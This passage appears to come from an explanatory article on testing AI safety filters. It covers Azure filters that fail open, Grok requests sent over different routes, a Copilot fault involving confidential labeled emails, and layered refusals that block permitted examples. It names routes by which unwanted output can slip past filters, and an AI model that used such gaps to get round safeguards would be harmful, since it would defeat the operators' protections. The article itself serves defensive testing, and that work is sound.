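A developer who uses Azure's filters can test for the first failure without waiting for an outage. The developer can feed the product the example of an unfiltered response in Microsoft's documentation and see whether it displays the answer. A safer product would hold the answer back, retry the filter and show an apology if the filter still didn't respond. An operator could let low-risk services fail open, but that choice should be deliberate.

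The useful test for Grok was to send the same requests by every route. A tester would first have had to list the routes, including public replies, the editing controls on X's site and mobile app, Grok's own app and website, and Grok Imagine. Testing 50 requests on six routes, with both free and paid accounts, would take 600 tests, few enough to repeat after every change. Someone would then have had to decide which differences in the results the company intended.

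Redmond thinks the Copilot fault would have been easy to catch, because confidential emails normally end up in Sent Items. A tester could put labeled emails with invented project names in every folder and ask Copilot about each one. Bertram recommends asking the same question before and after turning on the rule. Without the first answer, a tester might mistake a failed search for successful protection. Including an email from 2024 would also have revealed the date limit. The test has to run regularly because an update can break a rule that once worked.

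Operators can find differences in definitions by running every layer on a set of borderline examples they have already labeled under the product's own policy. The results show which forbidden examples pass all the layers and which permitted ones fail at least one. Running the same examples again with a new model or filter can reveal whether it has unintentionally changed the policy.

Complaints like Yoshioka's would be easier to resolve if the operator's logs recorded which layer caused the refusal. But showing this to users would go against McKenzie and colleagues' advice to make all refusals look alike. When one company runs the whole pipeline, it can follow that advice and still record the layer in private logs. This is harder on a cloud platform, where the customer who needs the log to fix a product could also be the attacker.
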